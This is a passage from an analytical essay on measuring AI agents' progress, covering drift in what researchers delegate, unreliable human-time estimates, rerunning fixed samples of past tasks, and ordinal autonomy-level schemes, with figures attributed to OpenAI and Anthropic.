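Grouping tasks by human time removes some of this drift, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Changes in what people delegate can also raise the overall rate. If a company's delegated tasks are half monitoring and half serving code, OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code give 52% overall. If monitoring grows to 80% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 68% with no change in the model. OpenAI's agents took on much more monitoring between January and August, although OpenAI measured this by the amount of text the agents produced, not by the number of tasks. OpenAI cautioned in November that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

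Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, the estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%.

Estimates of human time may drift as well, because fewer people now do the work unaided. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Someone in that position may start to estimate three hours for a job that takes six hours unaided. The job would then be counted in the two-to-four-hour band, making that band harder and lowering its success rate. AI estimators can err the other way, as when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro overestimated how long people needed for cybersecurity puzzles.

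Nobody will ever check some of these estimates. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic counts the project as work that people would not otherwise have done. In an index weighted by human time, a project like that could outweigh hundreds of ordinary tasks based on one person's guess.

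Measures of usage are even less stable. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agent time worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes notes that a switch to more expensive models could explain part of the increase. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time is a poor measure of how much they achieved.

### Rerunning a fixed sample of past tasks

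A company could distinguish improvements in models from changes in how people delegate work by giving every new model the same random sample of saved tasks. It would have to save the instructions, the tools and the code as it was when each task was first assigned, and judge every result by the same method.

Suppose OpenAI had done this in March and the October agents completed 38% of the saved two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents would then account for 15 points of the 23-point rise from 23% to 46%, and the change in tasks would account for the other 8. OpenAI could check this by running the March agents on October's tasks, just as NAEP checked its results by giving both versions of the reading test. If people also timed themselves on the saved tasks before AI changed how they work, the company would have human times unaffected by later habits.

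Anthropic already runs two small tests of this type. In one, each new model tries to speed up the same program for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the test is better evidence of the difference between models than of their effect on real research.

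The other test uses 129 points in real sessions where a researcher went in the wrong direction. Each model is given the work up to that point and proposes a next step. Another copy of Claude, which is also given how the session ended, judges whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

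Because the moments stay the same, the 13-point difference can't come from changes in delegation. The 64% figure depends on which moments Anthropic picked. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

Replaying a whole task is harder than replaying one decision because the researcher isn't there to answer the agent's questions. A fixed sample can therefore show whether an agent succeeds alone, but not how much help it would have needed. Like any anchor tasks, the saved tasks can also leak and go out of date. Leaks are especially hard to prevent because the original solutions are often part of the company's own code.

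### Levels of autonomy

Some schemes rank autonomy in levels, without using hours or success rates. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* rates how people organise coding agents as low, mid or high. At the low level, one agent does one job. At the mid level, several agents work separately, each in its own copy of the code. At the high level, a coordinating program keeps agents supplied with jobs from a queue, and a person steps in only when something fails.

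A team can identify its level from its set-up, without estimating anyone's working time. The definitions also stay the same when staff delegate harder tasks. But the levels are only ordinal, and a team at the high level may be running only simple jobs.

Anthropic has Claude score an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, where a high score means that the agent appears to act independently of explicit instructions. Routine checks on whether computer systems are working averaged 8.0, although they are not very difficult. Averaging the scores assumes that the steps between them are equal, which the definition does not ensure.

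Anthropic sorts its staff's tasks into four ordered levels of difficulty (trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended) and reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because an open-ended task might take a person two hours or two weeks.

OpenAI also states its own goals as levels. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. The two statements are compatible because the definition allows for human direction and has no required success rate.
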